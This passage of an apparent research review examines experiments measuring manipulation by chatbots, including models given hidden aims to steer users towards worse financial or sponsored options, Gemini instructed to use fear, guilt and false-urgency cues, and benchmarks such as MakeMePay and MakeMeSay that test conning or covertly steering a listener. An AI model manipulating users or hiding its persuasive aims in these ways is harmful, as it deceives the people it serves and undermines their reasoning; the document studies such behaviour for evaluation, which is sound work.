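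The chatbot hid its instruction both when it pushed people towards the better provider, which left them with more money, and when it pushed them towards the worse one. Tarsney would consider only the push towards the worse provider manipulative. On Susser and colleagues' account, the push towards the better one could also be manipulative if it worked by exploiting a weakness in how people decide. The result also suggests that the prosocial chatbots in PUPPET failed to persuade people because of what the chatbots were asked to do or what people already believed, not because benevolent aims are generally ineffective.

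Greubel and colleagues expected people to be more sceptical of a chatbot whose owner had something to gain. They therefore told other participants that their bank provided the chatbot and that another person, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which provider the participant chose. This made no detectable difference. With the bank's chatbot, 90% chose the better provider when the chatbot promoted it, and 35% chose it when the chatbot promoted the worse one.

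Participants did not know which choice would earn the bank its bonus, though, and some may have assumed that the bank was paid for giving good advice. The researchers also adjusted the chatbot's instructions for its new role and ran the conditions on different days, so this comparison is less reliable than one between people randomly assigned at the same time.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi and colleagues had people choose products using a search engine or a chatbot. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to select sponsored products, 61.2% of participants did, which Swissinfo describes as almost three times the rate for traditional search. In another condition, participants read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and each of those products had a "Sponsored" label. According to Greubel and colleagues, this disclosure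 did not significantly reduce the chatbot's effect. A version of the chatbot designed to persuade more subtly was somewhat less effective than the version without that restriction.

These results weigh against the view that chatbots persuade mainly because people don't know what the chatbots are for. However, shoppers are used to sponsored products, and a person with no strong preference loses little by accepting one. In a press release on the fund experiment (University of Bayreuth, 2026), Herweg argues that transparency about the use of AI is not enough and that providers should have to align their advice with customers' interests.

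### Changing what people believe about the speaker

Another way to study hidden influence is to keep the same model and change what people believe about it. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes such experiments, run with a colleague, Jung. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some of them that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. In both cases the partner was an LLM instructed to argue for the opposite of the participant's opinion.

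People who thought they were talking to an AI changed their opinions more and argued back less. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI won't change its position, which makes arguing seem pointless. Arguing strengthens people's existing beliefs because they have to think of reasons for them.

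Tomaino and Jung tested the explanation by changing people's motives for arguing. When they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading their partner, people argued more and the supposed AI's advantage shrank. The advantage disappeared when participants could not reply to the message, as Tomaino would expect if it came from a difference in how much people argued.

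In these conversations, the chatbot was less persuasive when it was presented as a human peer. People tend to fear the opposite from undisclosed AI, although a peer chatting about exercise routines is easy to disagree with. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, in which the supposed human was an expert, found no such difference. The one-way result fits the experiments on labelled policy messages, where naming an AI as the author had no detectable effect on persuasion.

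It is less clear whether people who argued less were also reasoning less. Some may have let weak claims pass because they couldn't be bothered to reply. Others may have given the opposing view a fairer hearing, since much arguing only defends an opinion the person already held. Both would produce the same number of objections, so the experiment would need to vary the quality of the model's arguments to tell them apart. If people who thought they were talking to an AI accepted bad arguments as readily as good ones, that would suggest less scrutiny.

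The messages also differed, because the model presented itself as a person in one group and as an AI in the other, and it responded to what participants wrote. A participant who objects to everything gets rebuttals, while one who listens gets a longer positive case.

### Showing people the instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested disclosing an aim more directly, in the experiment where revealing the chatbot's instructions halved its effect. One group saw no card, another saw a card and a banner with the EU's label for AI-generated content, and a third saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions. All three groups used the same chatbot. Its server received no information about which card a person had seen, so the chatbot could adapt only to what people wrote.

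The AI label had practically no effect. People who saw it moved 13.1 points, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 3.7 points from the group without a card. The label gave people little new information, since 98–99% in every group said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. The instructions therefore account for the halved effect.

Even without the card, participants had some indication of the chatbot's aim, because the researchers had introduced the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The card added the exact position the chatbot would defend, its method of persuading with facts and evidence, and its instruction not to reveal its goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed all of this together, so they can't say which part mattered. People expect a campaign to want their support, but learning that it told its chatbot to conceal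 this goal may make them distrust everything else the chatbot says.

Participants who had read the instructions reported more counterarguing, by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale, and rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale. They also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. Their anger hardly rose, and after the two compulsory rounds they wrote slightly more messages than the group without a card (3.4 against 3.0). This looks more like wariness than a refusal to listen. However, the researchers asked about counterarguing only after people had given their final opinions, so the reported counterarguing may be a result of resisting persuasion rather than its cause.

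Half of the effect remained after disclosure, so that half can't have depended on participants not knowing the instructions. On Susser and colleagues' account, it is therefore hard to call manipulation, at least if nothing else was hidden. The other half is harder to classify, because a rational listener who learned of the instructions would also have discounted the chatbot's claims.

The contrast with the bank and shopping experiments may come from how much people learned about the chatbot's aim. The bank's customers heard that money was involved but not which choice earned it, while the British participants could read what the chatbot would try to make them believe, and how. But the shoppers also knew which products the chatbot was promoting and mostly chose them anyway, so the amount of detail can't be the whole explanation. People may guard their political opinions more carefully than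 their choice of product.

### What failing to notice shows

Researchers often ask participants what they noticed to support the claim that influence was hidden. Salvi told Swissinfo that fewer than one in five participants had noticed that the chatbot was instructed to persuade them. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) describes an experiment in which 179 people did everyday tasks with a chatbot that showed no advertisements, slipped them into its answers or labelled them. The researchers did not tell participants that the experiment was about advertising, because that would have made them look for advertisements.

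Sabour and colleagues counted the participants who mentioned ulterior motives in their feedback without being asked about them. In the financial scenarios, 5 of 38 people (13.2%) did so after talking with the chatbot that had a hidden aim, and 11 of 38 (28.9%) after talking with the one that also had a list of tactics. Nobody did after talking with the helpful chatbot. In the emotional scenarios, the figures for the three chatbots, in the same order, were 8.1%, 9.7% and 2.5%, which are too close to distinguish with so few people. Most participants in every group called their chatbot helpful.

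Participants were more often suspicious of the chatbot with the list of tactics, yet the two chatbots steered people towards harmful financial options about equally often. Perhaps suspicious participants resisted while the others gave in more easily, or perhaps suspicion did not protect anyone. Comparing the choices of suspicious and unsuspicious participants would help show which explanation is right, though people may also become suspicious because they dislike the advice.

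Studies that ask people whether they noticed a chatbot's influence also need a comparison group. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 29.5% of the people who saw no AI label later reported seeing one. If a similar proportion falsely reported signs of manipulation, a study with no neutral chatbot would greatly overestimate how many people had noticed the influence. Shen and colleagues had the groups needed for this comparison and asked everyone how manipulative the chatbot had seemed, but they have not published the answers.

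Even a perfect measure of awareness would not show whether reasoning was bypassed. The bot in Moore and colleagues' game correctly weighed every fact it was given but did not detect that the persuader had withheld others. A person can also be fully aware of the influence and still give in to it, as Janice did to her father's guilt trip.

People may also notice one part of the influence and miss another. In the fund experiment, anyone could see which provider the chatbot recommended, but not that the researchers had picked it at random. People would therefore seem fully aware if they were asked only which option the chatbot favoured. Asking them why it favoured that option might show that they had misunderstood its purpose.

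### The same words with and without the aim

To isolate the effect of hiding an aim, an experimenter would have to show two randomly chosen groups exactly the same messages and tell only one group what the messages were meant to achieve. Neither the choice of arguments nor their tone could then explain a difference. Crossing the disclosure with the kind of message would reveal more:

| Message | Group that does not know the aim | Group that knows the aim |
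|---|---|---|
| Written to persuade | A | B |
| Written to inform | C | D |

If each letter stands for the average shift in that group, A − C is the effect of how the aim changed the text, and A − B is the effect of hiding the aim to persuade. Comparing B with D shows whether people respond differently to the two kinds of message when they know why each was written. If a chatbot told to persuade and a chatbot told to inform wrote the same paragraph about traffic, the experimenter could truthfully tell one group that it was written to persuade and another that it was written to inform. Any difference in opinion between the groups would have to come from what people believed about the aim. This would also fit Klenk's view that the same words can be manipulative from one speaker and not from another, although it would measure how people react to the aim, not whether the aim made the message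 manipulative.

None of the experiments with hidden aims described above showed people the same messages with and without disclosing the aim. The studies of labelled policy messages could keep the text fixed, but they disclosed who wrote it, not its aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr came closest, because they disclosed the aim and left the chatbot unchanged. But the conversations were live, and people who knew the aim argued back more, so the later messages could differ. They also cite earlier research on sponsored Facebook posts, which found that disclosure matters when it reveals an intention people had not already recognised. A fixed-message experiment should therefore ask a separate group to guess the aim from the text alone, since disclosing an aim everyone has already guessed would change little.

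Tomaino's results highlight a drawback of fixed messages. If much of a chatbot's influence depends on whether people argue with it, an experiment that prevents them from replying removes part of what it is meant to study. One compromise would be to write the opening messages in advance, let the conversation continue freely, and record people's opinions before and after their first reply. The first measurement would show the effect of disclosure when all participants have read the same text, and the second would show how much arguing back added to that effect.

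## Counting manipulative tactics in what the model says

Researchers who give a chatbot a hidden aim usually let the model choose how to pursue it. Others have studied those choices by labelling the tactics in the chatbot's messages. They measure *propensity*, which is how often a model uses manipulative cues, separately from *efficacy*, which is how much it changes people's beliefs or behaviour compared with a control condition. A model that often tried to frighten people but didn't change their beliefs or behaviour would have high propensity and no efficacy.

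### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

This approach grew out of a 2024 taxonomy by El-Sayed and colleagues. They distinguish outcome harm, which comes from what a person ends up believing or doing, from process harm, which comes from interference with the person's reasoning. On their account, rational persuasion can cause only outcome harm. For example, a chatbot might give someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and the person might then develop an eating disorder. Manipulation causes process harm whatever the person then does.

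El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm partly because outcomes are hard to foresee. Advice to count calories may help one user but endanger another who is underweight. A developer can't know who will read the advice, but can check whether the model shames or deceives people. The researchers also expect manipulation to cause bad outcomes more often, because it makes people worse at choosing.

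The philosopher Daniel Susser, one of the authors, had earlier proposed a definition with Roessler and Nissenbaum that required manipulation to be hidden and to succeed. The 2024 definition requires neither, and classes a text as manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs or behaviour, either exploits biases or misrepresents information, and is likely to impair the person's decision-making. Researchers can apply this to a transcript without knowing whether the reader noticed the manipulation or changed their mind.

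El-Sayed and colleagues then reviewed the literature and held workshops with academics to list ways a model might persuade. They sorted these into six groups: building trust, seeming human, personalising messages, deceiving, using manipulative strategies such as gaslighting or threats, and altering how choices are presented. They consider deception and manipulative strategies the most likely to cause process harm, and personalisation the least likely, because fitting a sound argument to someone's interests leaves their reasoning intact.

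### The Google DeepMind experiments

Akbulut and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the taxonomy, based an experiment on part of it. After consulting outside experts, they chose eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, othering and maligning (turning people against another group), casting doubt on the person's environment, casting doubt on the person's perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

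Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments, with one on policy, one on finance and one on health in each of three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,590 were in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. The policy questions included whether Britain should end a tax break for private schools. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects.

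Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the subject. About a third of them turned over cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of persuading them to take one side. Under *explicit steering*, the researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative cues. Under *non-explicit steering*, they did not mention the cues and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

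Akbulut and colleagues recorded two kinds of belief change. People who began on the opposite side from the model had "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who were neutral or already leaned the model's way had "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the model's end of the scale. For example, someone who started at 40 and talked with a model arguing for opposition had to finish at 20 or below to count as strengthened.

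The researchers also offered each participant two actions. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and give part of a bonus payment to a campaign group the researchers had invented. In the other experiments, they could ask to see an adviser, and could stake their bonus on their investment plan or give up some of it for a trial of the supplement.

### How reliably people and models recognise a cue

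Akbulut and colleagues counted the cues with an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's text. The judge labelled every reply in the policy conversations and found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The most common cues were appeals to fear, othering and maligning, and appeals to guilt.

These are percentages of replies, not of conversations. If cues occurred independently, at least one would appear in about 84% of explicitly steered conversations with five replies and in about 37% of other five-reply conversations. Cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower both figures. Even so, both groups contain some manipulative language, so the experiment compares more of it with less.

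On clear examples that university professors had labelled, the judge was right 94.8% of the time and found 93.8% of the cues. In simulated conversations where the model only had to help someone decide, the judge flagged 1.9% of replies, so it rarely mistakes ordinary help for manipulation.

The judge did much worse on difficult cases. For each cue, the researchers collected up to 100 replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and two people labelled each one. The updated judge matched the human labels only 57.3% of the time. When it reported a cue, the labellers agreed 69.9% of the time.

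Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. If two raters each call 10% of messages manipulative at random, they will agree 82% of the time, mostly because both say "no". Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Two such raters who agreed on 90% of messages would score only about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On a small sample of the difficult cases, experts and the judge scored 0.15, while experts and laypeople scored −0.046. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge has captured a more stable concept of the cues than laypeople have. But 0.15 is close to chance, so borderline messages hardly had an agreed answer for the judge to learn.

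Other researchers have had similar difficulties. For *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five students labelled group conversations as manipulative or not, and their agreement was 0.429 on Fleiss' kappa, which also corrects for chance. They found anger and shaming fairly easy to identify, but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence, probably because a reader needs to know what happened to tell a false denial from a true one. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, two trained raters scored 17 conversations for manipulation from 1 to 5 and gave the same score to only 35.3% of them, though their alpha of 0.61 shows that they often differed only slightly.

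Experts may be more consistent than crowdworkers. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) labelled eight tactics in messages from a board game about alliances. An LLM judge agreed moderately well with experts, while crowdworkers agreed with the experts much less. Agreement was high for apologies and compliments, which are easy to recognise from the wording.

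Researchers sometimes drop cases that raters disagree on. *CLAIM* (2025), a study of manipulation in courtroom dialogue, tried to keep only examples on which most raters agreed. This gives cleaner data, but a judge tested on it may look more accurate than it would in conversations where manipulation is subtle. Labelling errors also tend to hide real relationships, so a weak link between a cue and opinion change might mean only that the judge often mislabels the cue.

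### More manipulation, similar outcomes

The table gives the percentage of participants who showed each outcome, calculated from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences between the two AI conditions.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: flipped belief | 31% | 46% | 49% |
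| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 17% | 42% | 49%* |
| Finance: flipped belief | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened belief | 58% | 50% | 59%* |
| Health: flipped belief | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
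| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Comparing explicit steering with the cards seems to show that manipulation works, since 49% of opponents changed sides on policy instead of 31%. But a conversation differs from six cards in many ways. The model can answer objections, explain something again and bring in new facts, all without manipulating anyone. The two comparisons therefore measure different things:

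explicit steering − cards = effect of talking with the model instead of reading cards + effect of the instruction to manipulate

explicit steering − non-explicit steering = effect of the instruction to manipulate

Explicit steering and the cards differed by 18 points, and about 14 of those points also appeared without the instruction to manipulate. Comparing the two AI conditions is therefore more informative about manipulation, because people in both talked with the same model, which had the same kind of goal.

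Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more manipulative cues does not necessarily make a model more successful at influencing people. If cues had predicted success well, developers could have estimated a model's influence from its text before release, without recruiting thousands of people.

But their results don't rule out an effect of the cues. In all twelve rows the figure is at least slightly higher under explicit steering, although the rows are not independent because the same people appear in several of them. For flipped policy beliefs, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between the AI conditions runs from −2 to 10 points, so explicit steering could have made no difference or changed the mind of one more opponent in every ten.

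The instruction to manipulate also changed more than the number of cues. A reply with three sentences on guilt has less room for evidence, so the cues might persuade some people while the missing arguments make the reply less convincing to others. Only the non-explicitly steered model was told not to deceive, so some of the explicitly steered model's success could come from false claims that match none of the eight cues.

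All three significant differences come from finance and health, where the researchers did not count cues. In health, the non-explicitly steered chatbot may have been a poor persuader. Participants rated its knowledge at 2.78 out of 5, against 3.32 for the explicitly steered one, and it strengthened fewer people's beliefs than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training on medical topics made the model repetitive. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from a focus group, which the researchers had also invented.

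The differences between countries were large but provide little evidence about manipulation. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were less likely than the others to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to act, for example by signing a petition. However, this comparison combined all three conditions, including the cards, so Indian participants may have been more willing to sign petitions in general, rather than easier for an AI to influence.

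### Why a cue's correlation is not its effect

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether people's beliefs and actions changed more in policy conversations that contained a particular cue. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while maligning others and casting doubt on the person's environment were associated with more. The researchers revised these results after finding a mistake in their data filtering. They describe the results as exploratory and did not correct for the number of correlations tested.

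It would be easy to conclude that fear and guilt backfire. But cues have the same problem as the facts counted in the *Levers* experiments, because the model may have adapted them to the participant. Suppose it tries to frighten people mainly when they resist. In the invented example below, a fear appeal makes both receptive and resistant people 5 points more likely to change sides:

| | Changed sides after a fear appeal | Changed sides without one |
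|---|---|---|
| Receptive people | 13 of 20 (65%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Resistant people | 15 of 60 (25%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Everyone | 28 of 80 (35%) | 56 of 120 (47%) |

In the bottom row, appeals to fear appear to make people 12 points less likely to change sides, but only because resistant people heard more of them. Something similar could explain the result for guilt, especially since El-Sayed and colleagues cite earlier research in which guilt appeals increased compliance.

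The subject of the conversation could also make a tactic look more effective than it is. One American policy was to end federal funding for the public broadcasters NPR and PBS. A model arguing for this will naturally question whether the broadcasters are impartial, which counts as casting doubt on someone's environment because the definition includes raising questions about the news media. If people are more persuadable about broadcasting than about facial recognition, casting doubt will seem effective even if it contributes nothing. Long conversations cause a related problem, because they give the model more chances to use a cue and more time to argue well.

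### Assigning the tactics at random

Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, avoided some of these problems by deciding in advance which tactic people would see, so a resistant participant could not cause the AI to switch tactics. Their 120 participants each completed twelve tasks in which an AI gave advice. Some of the advice was neutral. The rest had a similar meaning but appealed to authority, emotional urgency, what other people do, or the common good. The researchers systematically varied the order of these conditions across participants.

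They scored each response with a "behavioural vulnerability index":

index = a × compliance + b × (1 − trust) + c × emotional reaction

Here a, b and c are weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, the index averaged 0.22 for neutral advice, 0.46 for appeals to the common good, 0.49 for social proof, 0.53 for emotional urgency and 0.58 for authority. It also rose with the intensity of the tactic. For authority, it rose from 0.41 at low intensity to 0.74 at high.

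A higher index does not necessarily mean that more people followed the advice, because the index also includes trust and emotion. Emotional language could raise the score by upsetting people, even if they then ignored the advice. Asif and colleagues describe the trust term as the change in people's trust in AI, so the index appears to count a loss of trust as vulnerability. Someone who saw through a manipulative message, became angry and rejected the advice could then score higher than someone who calmly accepted neutral advice.

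The messages also came from a procedure that searched for wording expected to be most persuasive while keeping the meaning similar. The same procedure supplied the intensity score, so the rise from low to high intensity mainly shows that the procedure could predict which messages would work. It doesn't show that those messages worked by being manipulative, since clearer or more confident wording might also have scored well.

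Asif and colleagues report two correlations between intensity and the index, 0.71 and 0.90, without explaining the difference. They also give the effect size (partial eta squared) as 0.41, but the value calculated from their test statistic is about 0.19. The participants came from academic mailing lists and professional online communities, so they may not be typical of the general population.

Assigning tactics is still a good idea, and researchers could do it in live conversations. At a random point, the software would assign the model's next reply to include a fear appeal or not, keeping the factual content the same, and then ask for the person's opinion. Detecting a 5-point difference in the share of people who change sides takes about 1,600 people per group, so testing all eight cues against a shared control group would take more than 14,000, unless adjusting for first ratings reduced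 the number.

### What the list catches and misses

Even a reliable count is useful only if the cues are in fact manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues define some cues so that they count only when the model does something wrong. An appeal to fear has to exaggerate or invent a danger, so the accurate photograph of a smoker's lung would not count, which agrees with Noggle's account. A false promise has to offer a reward that is very unlikely to arrive.

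Other definitions contain no such condition. Applied literally, they could include fair remarks in a conversation about the traffic charge:

| Cue | A fair remark that the definition could include |
|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Exhaust fumes from your drive reach the children at a school on the way |
| False urgency | The consultation really does close tonight |
| Doubt in environment | The newspaper got the cost of the charge wrong |
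| Doubt in the person's perception | You have misremembered what the council proposed |
| Social conformity pressure | Most of your neighbours support the charge |

A sensible judge might not count some of these remarks as manipulative, but would then be relying on a standard that the definition does not state. The definitions that do require a fault are also hard to apply, because the judge may need facts that are not in the transcript. To decide whether a chatbot has exaggerated a danger, for example, the judge has to know how great the danger is.

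The list also misses manipulation by omission. El-Sayed and colleagues included cherry-picking in their taxonomy, but it is not one of the eight cues. A chatbot that mentioned only the three favourable studies out of ten could receive a perfect score, and so could the persuader in Moore and colleagues' game. To detect omissions, a judge would need a list of the relevant facts to compare with the transcript.

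The control cards were selective too, and the health cards also contained invented reviews, such as one from someone who fell asleep in 15 minutes. These cards could be manipulative on the trickery account. The researchers later told participants the truth, but the cards did not provide a comparison with honest, balanced information.

Other accounts of manipulation would classify the two AI conditions alike. The model had a covert goal in both, so on Susser and colleagues' earlier definition the influence could be equally hidden. The researchers also told the model to win people over in both conditions, which is what matters on Klenk's account. The similar outcomes are therefore not evidence against either account. Participants in the policy experiments also saw little difference between the chatbots, rating the explicitly steered one 3.50 out of 5 for balance and the other 3.70.

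Google DeepMind's announcement of the research, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), defines manipulation differently again, as exploiting vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices. Its example is an AI that uses fear to push someone into an ill-informed decision that damages their health. This example combines a bad method with a bad result, whereas the experiments measure the two separately. Signing a petition about private schools is also not a harmful choice in itself. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that causing real harm would have been unethical, so their outcomes are only proxies for it. The company nevertheless uses these evaluations to test its models, including Gemini 3 Pro, for harmful manipulation.

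### How people respond to the tactics

Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as happening between two parties, but they count manipulative cues only in the model's replies. Researchers can learn more about the people talking to the model by asking them what they thought, observing how they respond when someone points out a tactic, or reading their side of the conversation.

For *Just the facts*, Costello and colleagues coded the comments people made after discussing a conspiracy theory with an AI. The categories included evidence and logic, expertise and trustworthiness, politeness and empathy, and anger. The expertise category covered both people who valued the AI's trustworthy sources and people who thought an AI had special access to the truth. Paying attention to sources is part of good reasoning, but believing something because a machine wrote it may not be, and we can't tell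 from a count of this category which was more common.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested the effect of showing people the manipulative tactics a chatbot uses. 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that labelled the manipulative tactics in the chatbot's messages, highlighted the relevant words and explained what hidden incentive they might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of people without the interface.

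This fits the idea that the tactics work partly because people don't recognise them. In an earlier pilot study, one of twelve participants said the labels explained a feeling of being pushed that had been hard to identify. But the interface revealed the chatbot's incentives as well as its tactics, and either could have made people wary. A warning might also lead people to reject sound advice. Researchers could test this by attaching the same labels to messages from an honest chatbot and checking whether people reject those too.

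The researchers also sorted 1,927 user messages into 16 ways of responding or pushing back. Users chose how to respond, so if those who challenged the chatbot changed their minds less, it might be because they disagreed more to begin with.

Close reading can show how such resistance develops. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their study of published conversations with DebunkBot, the chatbot that Costello, Pennycook and Rand used in 2024 to argue people out of conspiracy theories. They combined statistical modelling with reading the transcripts for recurring themes, and treated persuasion as an exchange in which each side responds to the other. Resistance was central among the people most invested in their theory.

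Many of the objections that Wardle and colleagues quote are about the chatbot rather than its evidence. One participant thought the chatbot took anything in writing as the truth. Another told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Wardle and colleagues call this negative anthropomorphism: attributing human failings such as gullibility to a machine and dismissing its arguments for that reason. Some participants argued that liberals had programmed all AI chatbots, and others were angry at having to debate a computer.

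A count of the chatbot's tactics would miss all of this. Two people could receive the same accurate reply, and one might take it as expert advice while the other took it as propaganda. This difference also affects how we interpret an average change in opinion. If people ignore good evidence because they believe the chatbot is naive, the small effect on them is a poor measure of the evidence's quality. Wardle and colleagues add that people who resist may end up with stronger beliefs than before or a lasting distrust of chatbots.

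The researchers also noticed that DebunkBot often behaved like a counsellor trained in motivational interviewing, a method of helping people find their own reasons to change. It asked open questions, affirmed what people told it, reflected their views back to them and summarised the discussion. The researchers had not named the method in their instructions, but they had asked the chatbot to build on the person's own reasoning and help them reflect. None of these techniques is on the list of eight cues. They could help someone think more clearly, or they could build a rapport that makes weak arguments easier to accept. A reader would need the rest of the conversation to judge which.

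Wardle and colleagues argue that randomised experiments are valuable for detecting an effect but not enough to explain it. DebunkBot produced about 1.4 million words from a single short prompt, and every conversation was different, so the experimenters controlled the prompt but not what each person read.

The transcripts have the opposite weakness, because they show in detail what people objected to but not whether the objection kept them from changing their minds. Someone determined to keep a belief might call the chatbot gullible only because that was the first reply that came to mind. Wardle and colleagues propose asking people before the conversation how they think an AI works and whose interests it serves. Their answers could not then be excuses for rejecting an argument they had not yet heard.

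## Whether different tests of manipulation agree

Experiments by Akbulut and colleagues showed that counting a model's manipulative tactics and measuring its effect on people can give different impressions of the model. To find out whether two tests measure the same thing, researchers can run both on the same models and compare the rankings. Psychologists check personality tests this way. Two tests of shyness should rank people similarly, which is called convergent validity, but a test of shyness and a test of arithmetic should not, which is called discriminant validity. If some models are generally more manipulative than others, tests of manipulation should agree with one another and agree less with tests of honest argument.

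Experiments with people are too expensive to repeat for a dozen or more models. Two recent studies therefore compared automated tests, in which software does the scoring and any listener is another LLM.

### Nine tests of fifteen models

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published tests and ran them on the same fifteen models, ranging from a small one released in 2023 to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4.1-mini played the simulated listener in the seven tests that need one. The last column of the table shows how closely each test's ranking followed the models' general capability, as measured by one test of knowledge and reasoning and another of following instructions.

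| Test | What the model has to do | Type, according to the researchers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a claim about a social or political issue | Rational | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | Rational | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Rational | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human's text more persuasive | Rational | 0.58 |
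| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant listener into something harmless | Rational | 0.50 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the listener to say a codeword without noticing | Manipulative | 0.58 |
| MakeMePay | Con the listener into donating money | Manipulative | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince the listener of a wrong answer | Manipulative | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Win a group over to a wrong answer | Manipulative | Not calculated |

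The researchers compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average over all pairs of tests was only 0.25, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.50. Seven different models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another.

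Unreliable tests would disagree even if they measured the same thing, so the researchers estimated how much of the disagreement was noise. A test's reliability is how closely the results from half of its items match the results from the other half. It allows a standard correction:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.9, correcting for unreliability raises an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.28. Eight of the nine tests had reliabilities of 0.82 or more, and the correction raised their average correlation only from 0.25 to 0.29. Researchers often expect at least 0.7 from two measures of one trait. The ninth test, Mislead Debate, was less reliable, partly because of a limit on message length, so both averages and the results below exclude it.

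Reliable tests that disagree this much can't all be measuring the same thing. Dementaviciute and colleagues could not tell which of the nine is right, because no test of persuasiveness is known to be correct. Even if the tests had agreed, they might all have measured something other than persuasion.

Agreement was weakest among the most capable models, which worry regulators most. It averaged 0.35 among the ten models the researchers ran on their own computers and 0.00 among the five more advanced models they accessed through the developers' services. Five models are very few to rank, and models of similar ability are harder to put in order. Still, a regulator trying to identify the most persuasive leading model would get an answer that depended on the test.

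### Rational persuasion and manipulation

The five tests of rational persuasion agreed moderately well with one another, with an average agreement of 0.56. Agreement was 0.03 among the three reliable tests of manipulation, and 0.06 between those three and the five tests of rational persuasion. This suggests that the manipulation tests measure something other than skill at honest argument, but not that they all measure the same thing.

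Much of the agreement among the rational persuasion tests may come from general capability, since more capable models tend to do better at most tasks. The correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat fell from 0.56 to −0.01 when the researchers removed the part of each ranking that capability predicts. The 0.56 average is therefore only weak evidence of a separate ability to persuade rationally.

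The manipulation tests also fit different accounts of manipulation. In MakeMeSay, the model loses if the listener guesses the codeword, so its influence has to stay hidden, as Susser and colleagues' account requires. But the listener loses nothing by saying the word, so the game hardly fits Barnhill's definition, which requires a result that is typically against the target's interests. MakeMePay is a swindle and fits her definition well. False Claim tests whether a model can give someone a false belief, which is the clearest case of trickery. A model could easily be good at one test and bad at the others.

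The classification of Benign Request is open to dispute. The model is instructed to talk the listener into something harmless and is given fifteen manipulative strategies that it may use or ignore. Dementaviciute and colleagues class the test as rational persuasion because the goal doesn't require manipulation. But they define manipulation by its method, as covertly exploiting a person's reasoning instead of openly engaging it. Most of the philosophers discussed earlier would call it manipulation to guilt someone into a harmless favour.

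On average, agreement was 0.40 higher between tests of the same type than between tests of different types. The researchers report that this gap would have been between 0.19 and 0.39 if they had classed Benign Request differently.

The weak agreement between the tests overall is much better established than the explanation for it. The researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests, such as by topic, length of conversation or method of scoring. The split between rational persuasion and manipulation had a p-value of 0.036, but this rose to 0.39 after correcting for the number of groupings tried, and none of the eighteen was significant after the correction. The figure of 0.03 for the manipulation tests is also an average of only three correlations.

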